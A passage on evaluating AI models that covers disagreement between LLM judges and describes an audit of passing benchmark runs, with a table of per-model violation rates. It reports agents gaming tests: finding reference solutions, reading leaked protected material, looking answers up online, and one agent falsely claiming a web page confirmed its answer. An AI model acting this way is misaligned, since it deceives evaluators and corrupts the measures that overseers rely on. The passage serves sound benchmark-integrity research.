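Both judges thought training had harmed the medical answers and improved the writing. They reached opposite verdicts on the science answers, so a developer who used only one judge would have been confident and possibly wrong. Disagreement like this is a good reason to have an expert read some of the answers.

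A whole-answer score is also an impression measure and, like others, tends to overlook fluently written mistakes. If a developer adds it to the training reward, as Xia and colleagues did for chat, training optimises the model against that score too. The developer then needs a different judge for the cross-check.

### Auditing the passes

Tests and judges usually assess only the finished work, whereas an audit covers how the agent produced it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent got it without showing the ability the task was meant to test, and call the unearned share of passes the *integrity gap*.

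An agent can get an unearned pass without cheating. One agent received only the opening lines of a web page but claimed that the page confirmed its answer, and it passed because the grading was too lenient. The researchers counted a pass as a violation only if the recording showed that the agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected its grade. A language model labelled each run, another challenged the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

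On SWE-Bench Pro, most violations involved finding the reference solution, the same problem that had led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations became much more common and then fell sharply in the latest models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations in 67% and Fable 5.1 in 11%, so differences in tasks don't fully explain the fall. The researchers don't credit the improvement to better-behaved models, because they used existing recordings and the agents didn't all have the same access to the internet or to the projects' histories.

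The audit relies on automatic judges, which the researchers checked on only 39 runs. Two researchers labelled the runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automatic labels matched theirs on all 31. Those were presumably the clearer cases, and 31 runs are too few to rule out occasional errors. Audits of passing runs also miss good work that the tests rejected, so they can't correct the score for it.

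Finding a violation lets the benchmark's maintainers repair the task, but blocking the recorded method may not be enough. One repair stopped the original method while leaving a copy of the protected material elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore run agents on each repaired task again and audit any new passes. In another case, three models had looked up the answer to a robot-design task online. After the researchers cut off internet access, the models made nine new attempts. None reached the online answer, and one solved the task honestly. But nine attempts could easily miss a less obvious way to the answer.
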